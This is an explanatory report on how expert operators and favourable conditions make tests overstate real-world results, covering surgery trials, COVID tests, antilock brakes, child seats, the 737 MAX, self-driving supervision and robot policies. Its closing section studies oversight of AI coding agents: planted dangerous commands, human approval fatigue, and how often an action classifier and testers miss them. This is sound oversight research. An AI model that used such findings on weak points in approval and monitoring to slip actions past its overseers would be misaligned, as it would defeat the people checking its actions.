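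### Reviews that matched the trials

Two large reviews of hospital charts found better results for ordinary surgeons, at least among patients with symptoms. *Can randomized trial outcomes for carotid endarterectomy be achieved in community-wide practice?* (Bunch and Kresowik, 2004) reported on more than 20,000 Medicare patients in ten American states. Among patients comparable to NASCET's, 6.9% had a stroke or died, compared with 6.5% in the trial. Among patients without symptoms, the figure was 3.8%, compared with 1.5% in ACAS.

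*Real-world replication of randomized controlled trial results for carotid endarterectomy* (Feasby, Kennedy and colleagues, 2007) found the same pattern in 3,283 operations in western Canada. The researchers had only in-hospital figures, which they extrapolated to 30 days. The estimated rate was 4.9% for patients with symptoms, as good as the major trials or better, and 4.1% for patients without symptoms, slightly worse than the trials. Rates varied widely between hospitals, and about 45% of hospitals exceeded the rates that clinical guidelines recommend.

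The reviews and Wennberg's study can both be right because they measured different outcomes. Deaths are a small part of the combined rate of 6.5%, so hospitals could match that rate even if twice as many of their patients died. The reviews may also have missed some strokes. Trial staff check every patient for strokes, whereas a chart review can find only those that were recorded. If mild strokes went unrecorded, the gap between ordinary surgeons' results and those of the trials was larger than it appears.

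Ordinary surgeons may have matched NASCET's results but not ACAS's because the ACAS complication rate was much harder to match. ACST, a later trial in patients without symptoms, accepted surgeons with stroke or death rates of up to 6% among their patients, and recorded a rate of 3.1%. That is about twice the ACAS figure and closer to the 3.8% and 4.1% in the chart reviews. The trials differed in other ways too, but we would expect this pattern if stricter selection of surgeons widens the gap between trial results and ordinary practice.

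Some of the gap came from practices that hospitals can change without hiring better surgeons. Bunch and Kresowik found that many hospitals underused measures known to reduce strokes and deaths, such as giving anti-clotting drugs around the time of the operation or closing the artery with a patch. Results improved over time. *Extra-Cranial Carotid Artery Stenosis*, a 2022 review, cites an analysis of 47 registries of patients without symptoms, in which the average rate of stroke or death fell to 2.3% by about 2003 and 1.7% by about 2010. The surgical results that ACAS published in 1995 were therefore a poor guide to practice at the time but fairly close to results 15 years later, at least in the high-volume registries that the analysis covered.

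### When a small gap changes the decision

A difference of two percentage points in surgical risk is about as large as the operation's benefit for patients without symptoms. Brott, Howard and Meschia (2025) reported CREST-2, which tested whether such patients still need a procedure now that drug treatment has improved. One of its two trials compared drugs alone with drugs plus endarterectomy, and the other compared drugs alone with drugs plus stenting, in which a doctor props the artery open with a mesh tube.

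The trials' patients had risk profiles similar to those of people with the condition in general, but the operators had to qualify to take part. Surgeons submitted their last 50 consecutive cases and needed a rate of stroke or death below 3%. Doctors who placed stents submitted their cases from the previous 12 months, and some then had to submit 3 to 25 more.

After four years, 3.7% of the endarterectomy group and 5.3% of the drugs-only group had had a stroke or early death that the trial counted, a difference that could be due to chance. Nine of the 617 surgical patients (1.5%) had a stroke within 44 days. If surgeons had caused strokes or deaths at the 3.8% rate that Bunch and Kresowik found, the surgical group's four-year rate would have been about 6.0%, and surgery would have looked worse than drugs alone. At the registries' later rate of 1.7%, the four-year rate would have been about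 3.9%, and the trial's conclusion would not have changed.

Stenting had a clearer benefit, with 2.8% of patients affected compared with 6.0% on drugs alone. About 1.3% of the stenting group had a stroke or died within 44 days, so the early risk would have to rise to about 4.5% to cancel the benefit. Some hospitals may come close to that. *Early Outcomes of Carotid Revascularization in Retrospective Case Series* (2021) cites a review of 21 registries of patients without symptoms. After stenting, rates of stroke or death exceeded 3% in nine registries, and stroke rates exceeded 4% in seven. After endarterectomy, only one registry exceeded 3%.

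Commentators disagree about how selective CREST-2 was. *CREST-2 Boosts Modern Medical Therapy* argues that its strict operator requirements probably reduced the risk below that of routine practice, and Currents' *Interpretation and Practice Implications of CREST-2* relays a similar criticism. According to a conference summary on CRTonline, however, approval depended on competence and not necessarily on long experience, and 228 doctors were approved to place stents. Both accounts could be accurate, because a competence test can exclude the worst operators without restricting a trial to the best.

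CREST-2 also gave its patients better drug treatment than many would get elsewhere. A central team oversaw their risk factors, health coaches telephoned them, and they could get the medicines free on request. Every group received this care, which probably left fewer strokes for a procedure to prevent. The trial may therefore overstate how safely ordinary doctors perform the procedures and understate how many strokes the procedures would prevent among people with ordinary drug treatment. The two errors partly cancel, but nobody has measured which is larger.

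### Home pregnancy tests

With a home test, the operator and the patient are usually the same person, so their effects on the result are harder to separate. *Diagnostic efficiency of home pregnancy test kits* (1998) combined five studies of 16 kits. The kits detected 91% of pregnancies when volunteers tested urine samples that the researchers supplied, but 75% when patients tested their own urine. The 95% confidence intervals, 84% to 96% and 64% to 85%, barely overlap.

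This 16-point drop is good evidence that a test on supplied samples overstates how well a kit works at home. It is sometimes taken as the difference between skilled and unskilled users, but it is weak evidence about skill because the volunteers were not described as experts and the two groups differed in other ways. The patients had to collect a sample as well as test it, and some may have tested too early in pregnancy or used diluted urine. They also had more reason to hope for a particular answer, which may have affected how they read a faint line. The two figures came from different studies, so differences between the kits may also have contributed.

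### The COVID test that did worse in untrained hands

The Innova test for COVID-19 seems to be a clearer case. It is a lateral flow device, a strip that shows a line if a swab contains enough viral protein. The British government considered it for mass testing in 2020, and Peto (2021) published the national evaluation in *COVID-19: Rapid antigen detection for SARS-CoV-2 by lateral flow assay*. Of the infections confirmed by PCR, the standard laboratory method, the device detected 78.8% when laboratory scientists used it, 70.0% when trained health workers did, and 57.5% when lay people did after teaching themselves from a written protocol. Some of the laboratory staff had performed several hundred of these tests.

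The three groups of operators tested different people, though, and the device's results depend heavily on viral load, the amount of virus in the sample. Peto's figures for the scientists and the health workers allow a fairer comparison because they are broken down by viral load (combined here into three bands).

| Viral RNA copies per ml | Detected by scientists | Detected by health workers |
|---|---|---|
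| Over 100,000 | 116 of 122 (95%) | 124 of 132 (94%) |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 25 of 32 (78%) | 19 of 38 (50%) |
| Under 10,000 | 15 of 44 (34%) | 13 of 53 (25%) |
| All | 156 of 198 (79%) | 156 of 223 (70%) |

If the health workers had tested people with the same mix of viral loads as the scientists did, and had kept their own detection rate in each band, they would have detected about 71% instead of 70%. Viral load therefore explains very little of the difference between the two groups. Most of the remaining difference comes from the middle band. Almost anyone could get the right answer when the sample contained plenty of virus, but the scientists did much better when it contained less. Peto mentions that weak positive results, which show a very faint line, were hard to interpret. Only 70 people fell in the middle band, so the size of the difference there is uncertain.

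The operator's contribution therefore depends on who is tested. It was about one percentage point among people with high viral loads and 28 points among people in the middle band. A trial that enrolled only people with high viral loads would have found that training makes little difference.

Peto gives no such breakdown for the lay testers, who detected 57.5% of infections, another 12.5 points lower. They tested the general public at regional centres, whereas the scientists and health workers retested people whose infection a PCR test had confirmed within the previous five days. Of the infected people the health workers tested, 59% had more than 100,000 copies per ml. If only 38% of infected people at the regional centres had that much virus, the health workers would have detected 57.5% there too. Readers can't tell from the published figures whether the lay testers were less skilled or tested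 people with less virus.

### Comparing self-testing with professional testing

*Rapid antigen testing for SARS-CoV-2 by lateral flow assay* (Futschik, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) reports three later British studies that tested the skill explanation more directly. The 15,418 participants, at community testing sites, either tested themselves or had a trained tester do it, and everyone also had a PCR test. Each study used a different device. People who tested themselves detected 50% of infections with Innova, 53% with Orient Gene and 72% with SureScreen. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in sensitivity between self-testing and professional testing. A small difference is still possible, but these studies are much better evidence about operator skill than a comparison between a laboratory and a public testing centre.

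The Innova result of 50% was almost 29 points below what the laboratory scientists achieved, so the laboratory figure greatly overstated how well self-testing would work. Professional testers at the community sites did not do significantly better than the public. Most of the gap must therefore have come from the people tested and the conditions, and training every member of the public to a professional standard would have closed little of it.

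Results from people without symptoms support this. *Study‐design in pandemics* recounts that in Liverpool, at sites where staff assisted with the testing, the Innova test detected only 28 of 70 infections (40%) among people without symptoms. That is below the 57.5% Peto reported for self-trained lay people. *Test performance of lateral flow rapid antigen tests for COVID-19* gives a figure of about 26% from routine results among Welsh care home staff without symptoms. These studies differed in too many ways to rank their operators, but help from staff did not make up for the difficulty of detecting infections in people without symptoms.

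Katzenschlager, Brümmer and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing SARS-CoV-2 antigen-detection rapid diagnostic tests*, reviewed 43 studies to inform World Health Organization guidelines. They used Cohen's kappa to measure how closely self-sampling and self-testing agreed with fully professional testing. Kappa is 0 when two testers agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. The pooled kappa was 0.91 (95% confidence interval 0.88 to 0.94), but most of the studies behind it examined self-sampling, in which people swab themselves and a professional does the rest. Only one of them compared complete self-testing with professional testing. Its kappa was 0.92, and the reviewers rated the certainty of that evidence as low.

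Kappa can also be high despite a noticeable loss of sensitivity. Suppose that 1,000 people take both tests, and that professionals find 100 positives while self-testers find 82 of those and no others. The two agree on 98.2% of people. They would agree on 83.4% by chance alone, so kappa is (98.2 − 83.4) / (100 − 83.4), or 0.89, which is within the review's interval. But the self-testers missed 18% of the infections that professionals found, the same proportional loss as between Peto's health workers and lay testers. The review's kappa therefore doesn't rule out the skill explanation, and the British studies are the stronger evidence against it.

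The review's sensitivity figures are similarly inconclusive. Pooled sensitivity was 66.1% for complete self-testing and 73.5% for self-sampling, with overlapping intervals, compared with 72.0% for professional testing in an earlier review. *Performance of self-performed SARS-CoV-2 rapid antigen test* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) pooled 45 studies and found a sensitivity of 77%. Differences of this size could easily come from differences in who was tested. In Katzenschlager's review, tests detected 77.4% of infections in people with symptoms and 38.1% in people without.

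Many of the self-testers may themselves have been unusually favourable operators. Nearly four-fifths of the self-testing data in the review came from testing sites rather than homes, and in one of the two self-testing studies that reported education, 98% of participants had at least finished high school. Neither fact proves that other people would do worse at home.

### Where skill matters less

People can make many mistakes with a test without changing its result. In the one study in Katzenschlager's review that recorded users' errors, 42% of participants failed to rub the swab against the walls of the nose, 24% did not rotate it for long enough, and about a third made mistakes when squeezing the tube. The test still detected 82.5% of infections, above the World Health Organization's target of 80%. But all the participants had symptoms, so many probably had enough virus to give a clear result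 even from a poor swab. The same study found that lay people and health professionals usually read the strip the same way when they had clear, illustrated instructions.

In surgery, how much the operator matters depends on the operation. *Hospital volume and surgical mortality* summarises a study of 14 procedures that compared hospitals with very low and very high volumes. After removal of part of the pancreas, 16.3% of patients died at very-low-volume hospitals and 3.8% at very-high-volume ones. For carotid endarterectomy, the figures were 1.7% and 1.5%. If volume is a fair guide to skill, a trial of pancreatic surgery at expert centres could give a far more misleading estimate of deaths elsewhere than the carotid trials did.

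Changing a procedure can reduce the skill it demands. In conventional carotid stenting, a doctor threads the equipment from the groin through the aortic arch, the bend in the main artery above the heart, and usually pushes a filter past the narrowed section of the carotid artery before treating it. Either step may dislodge debris that causes a stroke. In a newer technique, TCAR, the doctor goes in through the neck and reverses the blood flow before touching the narrowing. *Effectiveness of Transcarotid vs Transfemoral Carotid Stenting for Stroke Prevention* (Columbo, Martinez-Camblor and colleagues, 2025) cites early results in which the risk of stroke around the time of TCAR was 1.9%. The risk was similarly low for new and experienced operators, whereas experience made a difference with conventional stenting.

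Columbo and colleagues then followed Medicare patients treated between 2016 and 2019. Among those without symptoms, 5.1% had a stroke within three years of TCAR, compared with 9.2% after conventional stenting. After adjustment, the risk with conventional stenting was 1.69 times as high, and most of the difference arose in the first 30 days, when an operator's mistakes would matter most. But nobody has tested TCAR in a randomised trial, and its patients were more likely to have an experienced operator: the busiest quarter of operators treated 71% of the TCAR patients without symptoms, compared with 53% of those who had conventional stenting. The researchers adjusted for this, but some of TCAR's apparent advantage may still be due to the doctors who chose to adopt it.

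## Vehicle and robot tests with trained operators and favourable conditions

Engineers who test a vehicle choose the driver, much as trial organisers choose surgeons, but they also choose the road, the weather and the kind of emergency. The effect of these favourable conditions is hard to separate from the effect of the driver's skill, because tests with expert drivers usually also take place on closed tracks.

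### Antilock brakes on the track and on the road

In an emergency, many drivers press the brake pedal so hard that the wheels lock. A car with locked front wheels keeps going straight however the driver steers, and one with locked rear wheels can spin. Antilock brakes detect when a wheel is about to lock, then release and reapply its brake many times a second, so the driver only has to keep pressing the pedal firmly.

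The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), tested these brakes with expert drivers in Ohio between 1988 and 1991. Kahane and Dang (2009), in *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs*, report that the vehicle stayed straight in all 494 sudden straight-line stops made with the system on, on surfaces from dry concrete to gravel. With the system off, vehicles slewed in some stops on every surface, including 72 of 88 on one slippery coating. The system cut the typical stopping distance by 5% on dry concrete and 14% on wet asphalt or concrete. It lengthened stops by 28% on gravel, where locked wheels stop a car sooner by ploughing up stones in front of them.

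Brake experts expected antilock brakes to make crashes fewer and milder. NHTSA's analysts checked this using car models from just before and just after they gained antilock brakes, comparing crashes the brakes might affect with crashes they could hardly affect. Between 1989 and 1993, the cars without antilock brakes had 431 fatal run-off-road crashes and 1,021 fatal collisions with other vehicles on dry roads, a ratio of 0.42. The cars with antilock brakes had 463 and 858, a ratio of 0.54. Relative to the dry-road collisions, fatal run-off-road crashes were 28% more common in the cars with antilock brakes. Kahane and Dang repeated the analysis with later data and slightly different categories.

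| Change in cars' fatal crashes with antilock brakes | 1989–1993 | 1995–2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Running off the road | +28% | +9% |
| Colliding with another vehicle on a wet road | −24% | −12% |
| Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or animal | −27% | −13% |
| All fatal crashes | about 0 | −1% |

The later increase in run-off-road crashes has a 90% confidence interval from 3% to 15%, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. On wet, snowy or icy roads, where the brakes are most likely to activate, the increase was 34%.

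These figures cannot be used to work out how inflated the track results were, because the track tests measured stopping distance and stability, whereas the crash records count crashes. But the benefit carried over to the emergency most like the track test. On wet, snowy or icy roads, cars with antilock brakes had 37% fewer collisions with other vehicles in which their own driver was at fault, including non-fatal crashes. These were ordinary drivers, so a lack of skill cannot be the whole reason for the disappointing fatality figures.

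### Why more cars ran off the road

Antilock brakes make little difference in most fatal crashes. Among the older cars in the first analysis, 81% of fatal collisions with other vehicles happened on dry roads, where the brakes barely shorten a stop. This helps explain the small overall benefit, but not why one type of crash became more common.

Untrained braking could explain why antilock brakes did worse on the road than in tests. The expert drivers knew to press the pedal firmly while steering gently. Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2001), in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1*, describe a national telephone survey in which many drivers did not know what antilock brakes did, or whether their own car had them. Drivers often misinterpreted the feedback from the pedal, and those who lift their foot in surprise lose the benefit. From 1995, regulators, carmakers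 and insurers taught the public to keep pressing, and the increase in fatal run-off-road crashes with antilock brakes shrank from 28% to 9%. Kahane and Dang suspect that better understanding was partly responsible. Better hardware probably wasn't the reason, because cars with the latest systems showed about the same increase as cars with older ones.

Mazzae, Barickman and colleagues (2003) later tested the skill explanation more directly by putting ordinary drivers on a track. In *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 5.2/5.3*, they recruited people through a newspaper advertisement and fliers, used a ruse, and then sent a vehicle into their path at a mock intersection. Antilock brakes significantly reduced crashes on wet pavement. Some drivers steered too much, but this did not lead to a significant number of road departures. The brakes therefore still helped when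 ordinary people replaced the experts, and the test did not reproduce the problem in the crash records. That problem is probably caused by something that a track test leaves out.

Alcohol may explain the early increase in run-off-road crashes. Kahane and Dang summarise a 2002 analysis by Harless and Hoffer, who found that the increase was almost confined to drivers who had been drinking. Between 1993 and 1995, drinking drivers of cars with antilock brakes had 64% more fatal crashes than expected, while sober drivers had 11% fewer. By 1996–1998 the increase had disappeared even among drinking drivers, perhaps because they had learned how the brakes worked. Testers have good reason to keep drunk drivers off the track, but excluding them is still a form of participant selection.

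Track tests also left out cars that were already sliding when the driver braked. Hard braking on a wet road uses up much of the tyres' grip, so even moderate steering can start a skid, which antilock brakes alone usually cannot correct. Electronic stability control can correct it by braking individual wheels. NHTSA estimated that adding stability control to cars with antilock brakes cut fatal run-off-road crashes by 36%. Since antilock brakes alone raised these crashes by an estimated 9%, the two systems together cut them by about 30% (1.09 × 0.64 ≈ 0.70). That fits the skidding explanation but doesn't prove it, because stability control also prevents skids unrelated to antilock brakes.

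The evidence for riskier driving is weaker. Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues measured the speed of passing cars on Ohio highways with a laser gun and used number plates to identify those with antilock brakes. They found no significant difference in speed. The cars with antilock brakes were slightly faster at all four sites, but the difference would be in the same direction at all four by chance one time in eight. Newer cars also went faster, and were presumably more likely to have the brakes. The researchers concluded that drivers were not adapting their behaviour on real roads, but daytime speeds at four sites can't establish that, because a driver might keep to the same speed on a highway and still take a wet bend faster at night.

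Kahane and Dang concluded that the cause remained unknown, even after NHTSA's nine-part research programme. Inexperience probably explains part of the early increase. The drivers and conditions missing from the track are more plausible explanations for the rest than a general lack of skill, but nobody has shown which of them matters.

### Child seats fitted by experts

In crash tests of child seats, the skilled operator is the person who fits the seat. The US test rule, *49 CFR 571.213* (eCFR, 2024), requires laboratories to install the seat on a bench according to the maker's instructions. Using a load cell, they set the tension of the belts that hold the seat at 53.5 to 67 newtons (roughly the weight of 5.5 to 7 kg). They tighten the harness until a pull of 9 newtons moves it 7 mm from the dummy, and then simulate a frontal crash at 48 km/h.

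Parents install child seats without a load cell. In 2011, observers in 17 US states inspected child seats in vehicles without warning, one seat per vehicle. According to *Additional Analysis of National Child Restraint Use Special Study*, 49% of the 3,383 seats with complete records had at least one fault that might reduce protection in a crash. The observers used a lenient standard, counting a seat as loose only if it moved more than two inches sideways, twice the recommended limit.

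In 25.8% of forward-facing seats, the seat belt was left unlocked, so its reel could still let out more belt. This was the most common fault in these seats. Laboratories cannot make this mistake because the rule specifies test belts without reels. The crash test therefore combines an expert operator with an easier task.

Recruiting confident parents would not have given testers a realistic result. Drivers who described themselves as very confident still misused 38.4% of seats, only about 11 percentage points below the overall rate. Seat design made a larger difference. NHTSA (2015) put misuse at 59% for car seats but 20% for boosters, which leave the operator less to get wrong because they only raise a child so that the vehicle's own belt fits.

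A more recent figure is higher. AAA (2026), the American motoring organisation, reports that 73.7% of the seats checked by child-seat technicians in 2025 were misused, and Michigan Public (2026) gives the number of checks as almost 60,000. This is weak evidence that misuse has risen since 2011, because parents who go to a technician may already suspect a problem, and the technicians counted any use the manufacturer did not intend, whereas the survey counted only faults that might reduce protection. Earlier estimates also varied widely, and *Child restraint misuse* (2025) cites a range from 70% to 95%.

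These rates don't measure how much protection is lost through misuse. To use invented figures, if a correctly used seat prevented 70% of deaths and a misused one prevented 50%, then with 49% misuse, seats would prevent about 60% of deaths overall, and a forecast based on correct use would be 10 points too high. If misused seats prevented only 20%, the forecast would be about 25 points too high. It is fairly certain that the operator causes most of the difference between laboratory and road results, but much less certain how large that difference is in injuries or deaths.

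### Pilots in the Boeing 737 MAX certification

A safety assessment can also rest on an assumption about operators that nobody has tested under realistic conditions. MCAS, flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX, could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would recognise an unintended activation and respond correctly. Two of the aircraft crashed after such activations, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019.

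The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined that assumption in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). The safety assessment covered how pilots would respond to unintended MCAS operation, but the crews faced several alarms and alerts at the same time and did not react as predicted. The rules were partly at fault. According to AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019), guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, allowed manufacturers to make assumptions about pilots' responses but gave no clear direction about considering several alerts at once.

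According to Koenig and Krisher in *Safety board*, Boeing held that the pilots should have been able to diagnose the problem quickly and follow a longstanding procedure. Boeing's position attributes the gap to the operators, whereas the NTSB's criticism attributes it to the conditions. Both explanations could be true, since a very skilled crew might have coped with all the alarms. The NTSB stated that its report did not analyse the accident pilots' actions, so the report is not evidence that they were less skilled than other airline crews. The report is good evidence that the conditions Boeing assumed were too favourable, but it cannot show how much of the gap they caused.

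A fair test would give the same pilots the same fault, with and without the other alarms. The NTSB made seven recommendations, which Aerospace America describes as a call to consider how the average pilot might react to every alert that could accompany a failure. Boeing had not done this the first time. Before the 737 MAX returned to service, regulators from the United States, Canada, Brazil and Europe brought in airline crews with different levels of experience to evaluate the revised training in simulators. Using line pilots (who fly an airline's ordinary routes) made the operators more representative, but the emergency could not surprise them because anyone who evaluated the aircraft in 2020 knew what had gone wrong with it.

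### People who supervise automated cars

Companies often test self-driving systems with a trained safety driver, who watches the road and takes over when the system makes a mistake. The crash rate in such a test depends on both the system and the driver. Suppose a system makes 100 dangerous errors in a million miles, and every error the driver misses causes a crash. If a safety driver catches 99 of the errors, there is one crash. A car owner who is only nine percentage points worse at catching errors would catch 90 and have ten times as many crashes.

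The figures are invented, but the gap could plausibly be that large. A safety driver is paid to expect errors, while an owner who has driven for months without one has little reason to keep looking for them. Posky reports in *IIHS Praises Automatic Rear Braking While Condemning Partially Automated Driving* that American insurers' research bodies found that supposedly self-driving systems added nothing to safety, while features such as automatic braking were a net benefit. Automatic braking works without a supervisor, so we would expect this contrast if owners supervise badly. But it may equally be that the supervised systems would prevent few crashes even with an attentive driver, so attributing the contrast to operators is tentative.

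Waymo's driverless taxis have no safety driver whose skill could inflate their crash record, but the company decides which cities and roads they serve and can stop the service in bad conditions. These restrictions don't bias the record as a forecast for Waymo's passengers, who travel on the same roads under the same rules. The record would be a poor forecast for a car that its owner could take down an icy country lane. A comparison with human drivers is fair only if they drove on similar roads in similar conditions.

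### Robots with their developers at the controls

The 2015 finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, run by the US military's research agency, tested teams of robots and remote operators on a simulated disaster mission. Most of the operators had helped to develop the robots, so they knew the machines far better than a firefighter would, but they still made serious mistakes. In *What happened at the DARPA robotics challenge finals*, Atkeson, Benzun and colleagues (2018) concluded that reducing operator errors was the most cost-effective way to improve the robots' performance. They recommended training and practice, along with software to detect and prevent errors.

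Operators also matter in other accounts. Boston Engineering (2022) summarises a study of human–robot interaction at the challenge, whose observers found that success depended on high levels of technique and training. ASME's *5 Lessons from the DARPA Robotics Challenge* recommends finding ways for robots to survive operator errors as well as avoid them.

Atkeson and colleagues relied on their own team's observations and on other teams' voluntary reports of what had gone wrong. These reports may be biased, though the direction isn't clear, because developers may prefer to blame operator error rather than the robot's design, or may not notice the error at all. The authors' own team practised extensively and its robot did not fall, but this is hard to attribute to practice alone because the team had also added sensors, monitored the robot for errors and let the operator choose how closely to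 control it.

The finals are therefore good evidence that operators affect a robot's results, but measuring how much expert operators inflate those results would require novices to attempt the same tasks with the same robots. The developers made many errors even after months of practice, so novices would probably have made more, and the teams' scores would have overstated what a fire brigade could do with the robots. But an interface simple enough for novices might also have helped the developers, which would have made the gap between the two groups smaller.

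### How developers help a robot without meaning to

Many newer robots have no remote operator. Instead, a program trained on recorded demonstrations, called a learned policy, controls the arm. The developer's skill can still affect the result, because somebody has to choose the objects, arrange the scene before each trial and decide afterwards what counts as a success.

The developer's own laboratory is a favourable place for a test. *AutoEval* (2025) points out that policies are so sensitive to lighting, camera angles and the type of robot that other institutions struggle to reproduce a setup even with identical objects and hardware. A developer who records the demonstrations and runs the test in the same room keeps all of these constant without trying to. The choice of objects can also help. If the demonstrations used a matt plastic cup, the test will probably use the same cup rather than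 a shiny one that the robot would drop.

A developer who resets the scene can also help the robot. Someone who knows that the robot reaches better to the left may put the cup slightly to the left, perhaps unconsciously, and may do so more often for a favoured policy. *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* (2026) describes a protocol that makes this difficult. The operator restores each starting layout from a photograph and sees only an anonymous label for the policy. Each policy runs three trials on every layout, and the order of the policies rotates. The researchers added two more policies for comparison after the original blinded sessions, using the same saved layouts.

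Like randomisation, blinding protects only the comparison. An operator who unknowingly makes the task easier for every policy will raise all their scores.

Rules about which trials count can affect results more than the placement of a cup. *WorldEdge* (2026) tested five learned policies in simulated houses. It excluded 141 of the 300 scheduled tasks because their goals were already met at the start, and another 10 because the simulator could not check their goals. These exclusions made the test more accurate, even though their number looks suspicious. Without them, a robot that never moved would have "completed" 141 tasks, or 47% of the total.

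The researchers' measure of success is more open to question. Under the strict rule, every goal of a task had to hold for two seconds after the robot let go and the objects had settled. None of the five policies succeeded at any task. The researchers then added a looser measure, which counted an interaction whenever the target object moved at least 3 cm, and later used it to compare the policies. They disclose this, and a looser measure was reasonable for the comparison because five scores of zero cannot show which policy is better. But a robot could score as well by knocking a cup across the table as by picking it up. Anyone who read the interaction rate as a success rate would be badly misled, though not because of the operator or the conditions.

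Some robot tests screen the scenes beforehand. In *E0.5* (2026), the evaluation software first tries each simulated scene with a scripted expert, a hand-written program for the task, and tests the policy only on the scenes that pass. This removes scenes in which the task is impossible, which are no use for judging the policy. It may also remove scenes that are merely difficult, which a robot in a home would still face. If the software rejected one scene in ten, and the policy would have failed in all of those, a reported success rate of 80% would correspond to 72% across all the scenes.

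### Changing the conditions and the evaluator

Simulation helps isolate the effect of conditions because no human operator takes part and researchers can run the same policy in easier and harder settings. *E0.5* tested a policy on 50 simulated two-armed tasks after training it on 50 demonstrations of each task in clean scenes. The policy succeeded in 89.3% of trials in clean scenes with familiar instructions, but in 79.9% when the researchers varied the background, clutter, lighting and table height and used unfamiliar instructions.

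Operator skill cannot explain this 9.4-point drop. The test does not separate the effect of the new scenes from that of the new instructions. The variation was also mild in some respects. The table was at most 3 cm lower than usual, extreme lighting had a probability of only 2%, and the head camera never moved, although policies are sensitive to camera angle. The drop in a real home could easily be larger.

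Less familiar tasks can be much harder. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) tested several policies in simulation on tasks that require common sense about objects, and none succeeded more than 30% of the time on any task. Success fell below 20% when something covered or partly hid the target, and to zero when the target was inside something else. All the policies had been trained further on DROID, a widely used collection of robot demonstrations in which such situations are rare. Despite their different designs, the policies tended to fail in the same ways, so the researchers suspected that the shared training data was the cause.

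The 30% and 89.3% results came from different policies, robots and tasks, so the difference between them does not measure inflation. It does suggest that a high score on tasks like those in the training data is a poor guide to performance on other tasks. The training-data explanation is plausible but remains a hypothesis, since the researchers did not report retraining the policies on demonstrations of the missing situations. Both papers also use simulated physics, which differs from real physics.

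In tests on real robots, camera position, the wording of instructions, the starting position of objects and the height of the table can all vary at once. Five values for each of these four factors give 625 combinations. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) used more than 700 real trials for each of three tasks to study which combinations are most informative to test. According to the paper, general-purpose robot policies still struggle in ordinary environments. A developer who runs 20 trials at one table has tested a tiny part of the possible conditions, and probably one of the easier parts.

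Even a deliberate change of conditions can be hard to interpret. In *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn*, the robot had to lift the lid of a pot by a small, shiny knob before putting an object in place. The researchers acknowledge that this changed the layout, the type of grasp and the length of the task all at once. A lower success rate would show that the robot copes badly with the new situation, but not which of these changes caused the difficulty.

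Outside evaluators can reduce the advantage a developer gets from choosing the test. *RoboArena* (2025) organised more than 600 paired trials of seven general-purpose robot policies at seven academic institutions. The evaluators chose their own tasks and surroundings, and did not know which policy was which. The study found that this ranked the policies more accurately than conventional, centralised tests. However, the evaluators were at universities and used the same DROID robot platform, and a ranking can be accurate even if every policy would do much worse in a home. The results therefore do not show how the robots would perform for a household that has never owned one.

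## Paid testers, experts and simulated users as stand-ins for ordinary users

Most people who approve an AI agent's actions are doing their own work, and they can lose their own files if they approve the wrong action. In tests, the approvers are usually paid participants working on an invented project. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that empirical research on overseeing AI relies heavily on controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks. The results are a good guide to ordinary use only if these participants are about as watchful as real users.

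### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

Before making its action classifier the default in Claude Code in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in an environment built for the purpose. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, because only the displayed text changed. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not which behaviour it was measuring.

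The testers refused 13.6% of the commands (143), while the classifier blocked 89% (937). Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed 6 that testers had refused. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
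| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

With this many testers, random variation could move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way.

Testers added very little to the classifier. They caught 15% of the commands that it blocked but only 5% (6 of 116) of those that it missed. If testers and the classifier had failed independently, testers would have caught about 16 of those 116. Blocking every command that either the testers or the classifier caught would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, less than one percentage point more than the classifier alone.

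Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. A plausible explanation is "approval fatigue", which Anthropic had already described, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers, who would have missed the command early on too. To separate fatigue from this selection effect, the vendor would have to compare people with equally long sessions who saw the command at different points.

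*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats attention as a limited supply that every needless prompt uses up, so a safeguard that asks less often may catch more. Its results come from modelling, not from studies of people. Yan's study of people without software backgrounds did not support this idea. Participants asked to approve every action answered 18 prompts and blocked 59.6% of the agent's overreach. In another group, a model let the safest-looking actions through, so participants answered only 10 prompts, and they blocked 53.9%. But 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

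The classifier's 89% may overstate the protection it gives in practice, because it counts blocked commands, and users may still be asked to approve some of those. Anthropic says that after a block Claude usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user for approval. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If the testers were asked to approve a tenth of the blocked commands, and did so as readily as they did in the study, about 81 more would run and the share caught would fall from 89% to 81%. The fall would be smaller if people checked commands more carefully after the classifier had blocked them.

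Anthropic did not publish a false-block rate from the study. Gusto, one of the companies using the classifier, has had a denial in about 10% of its sessions since mid-May, but that figure doesn't separate correct blocks from false ones.

### The likely direction of the bias

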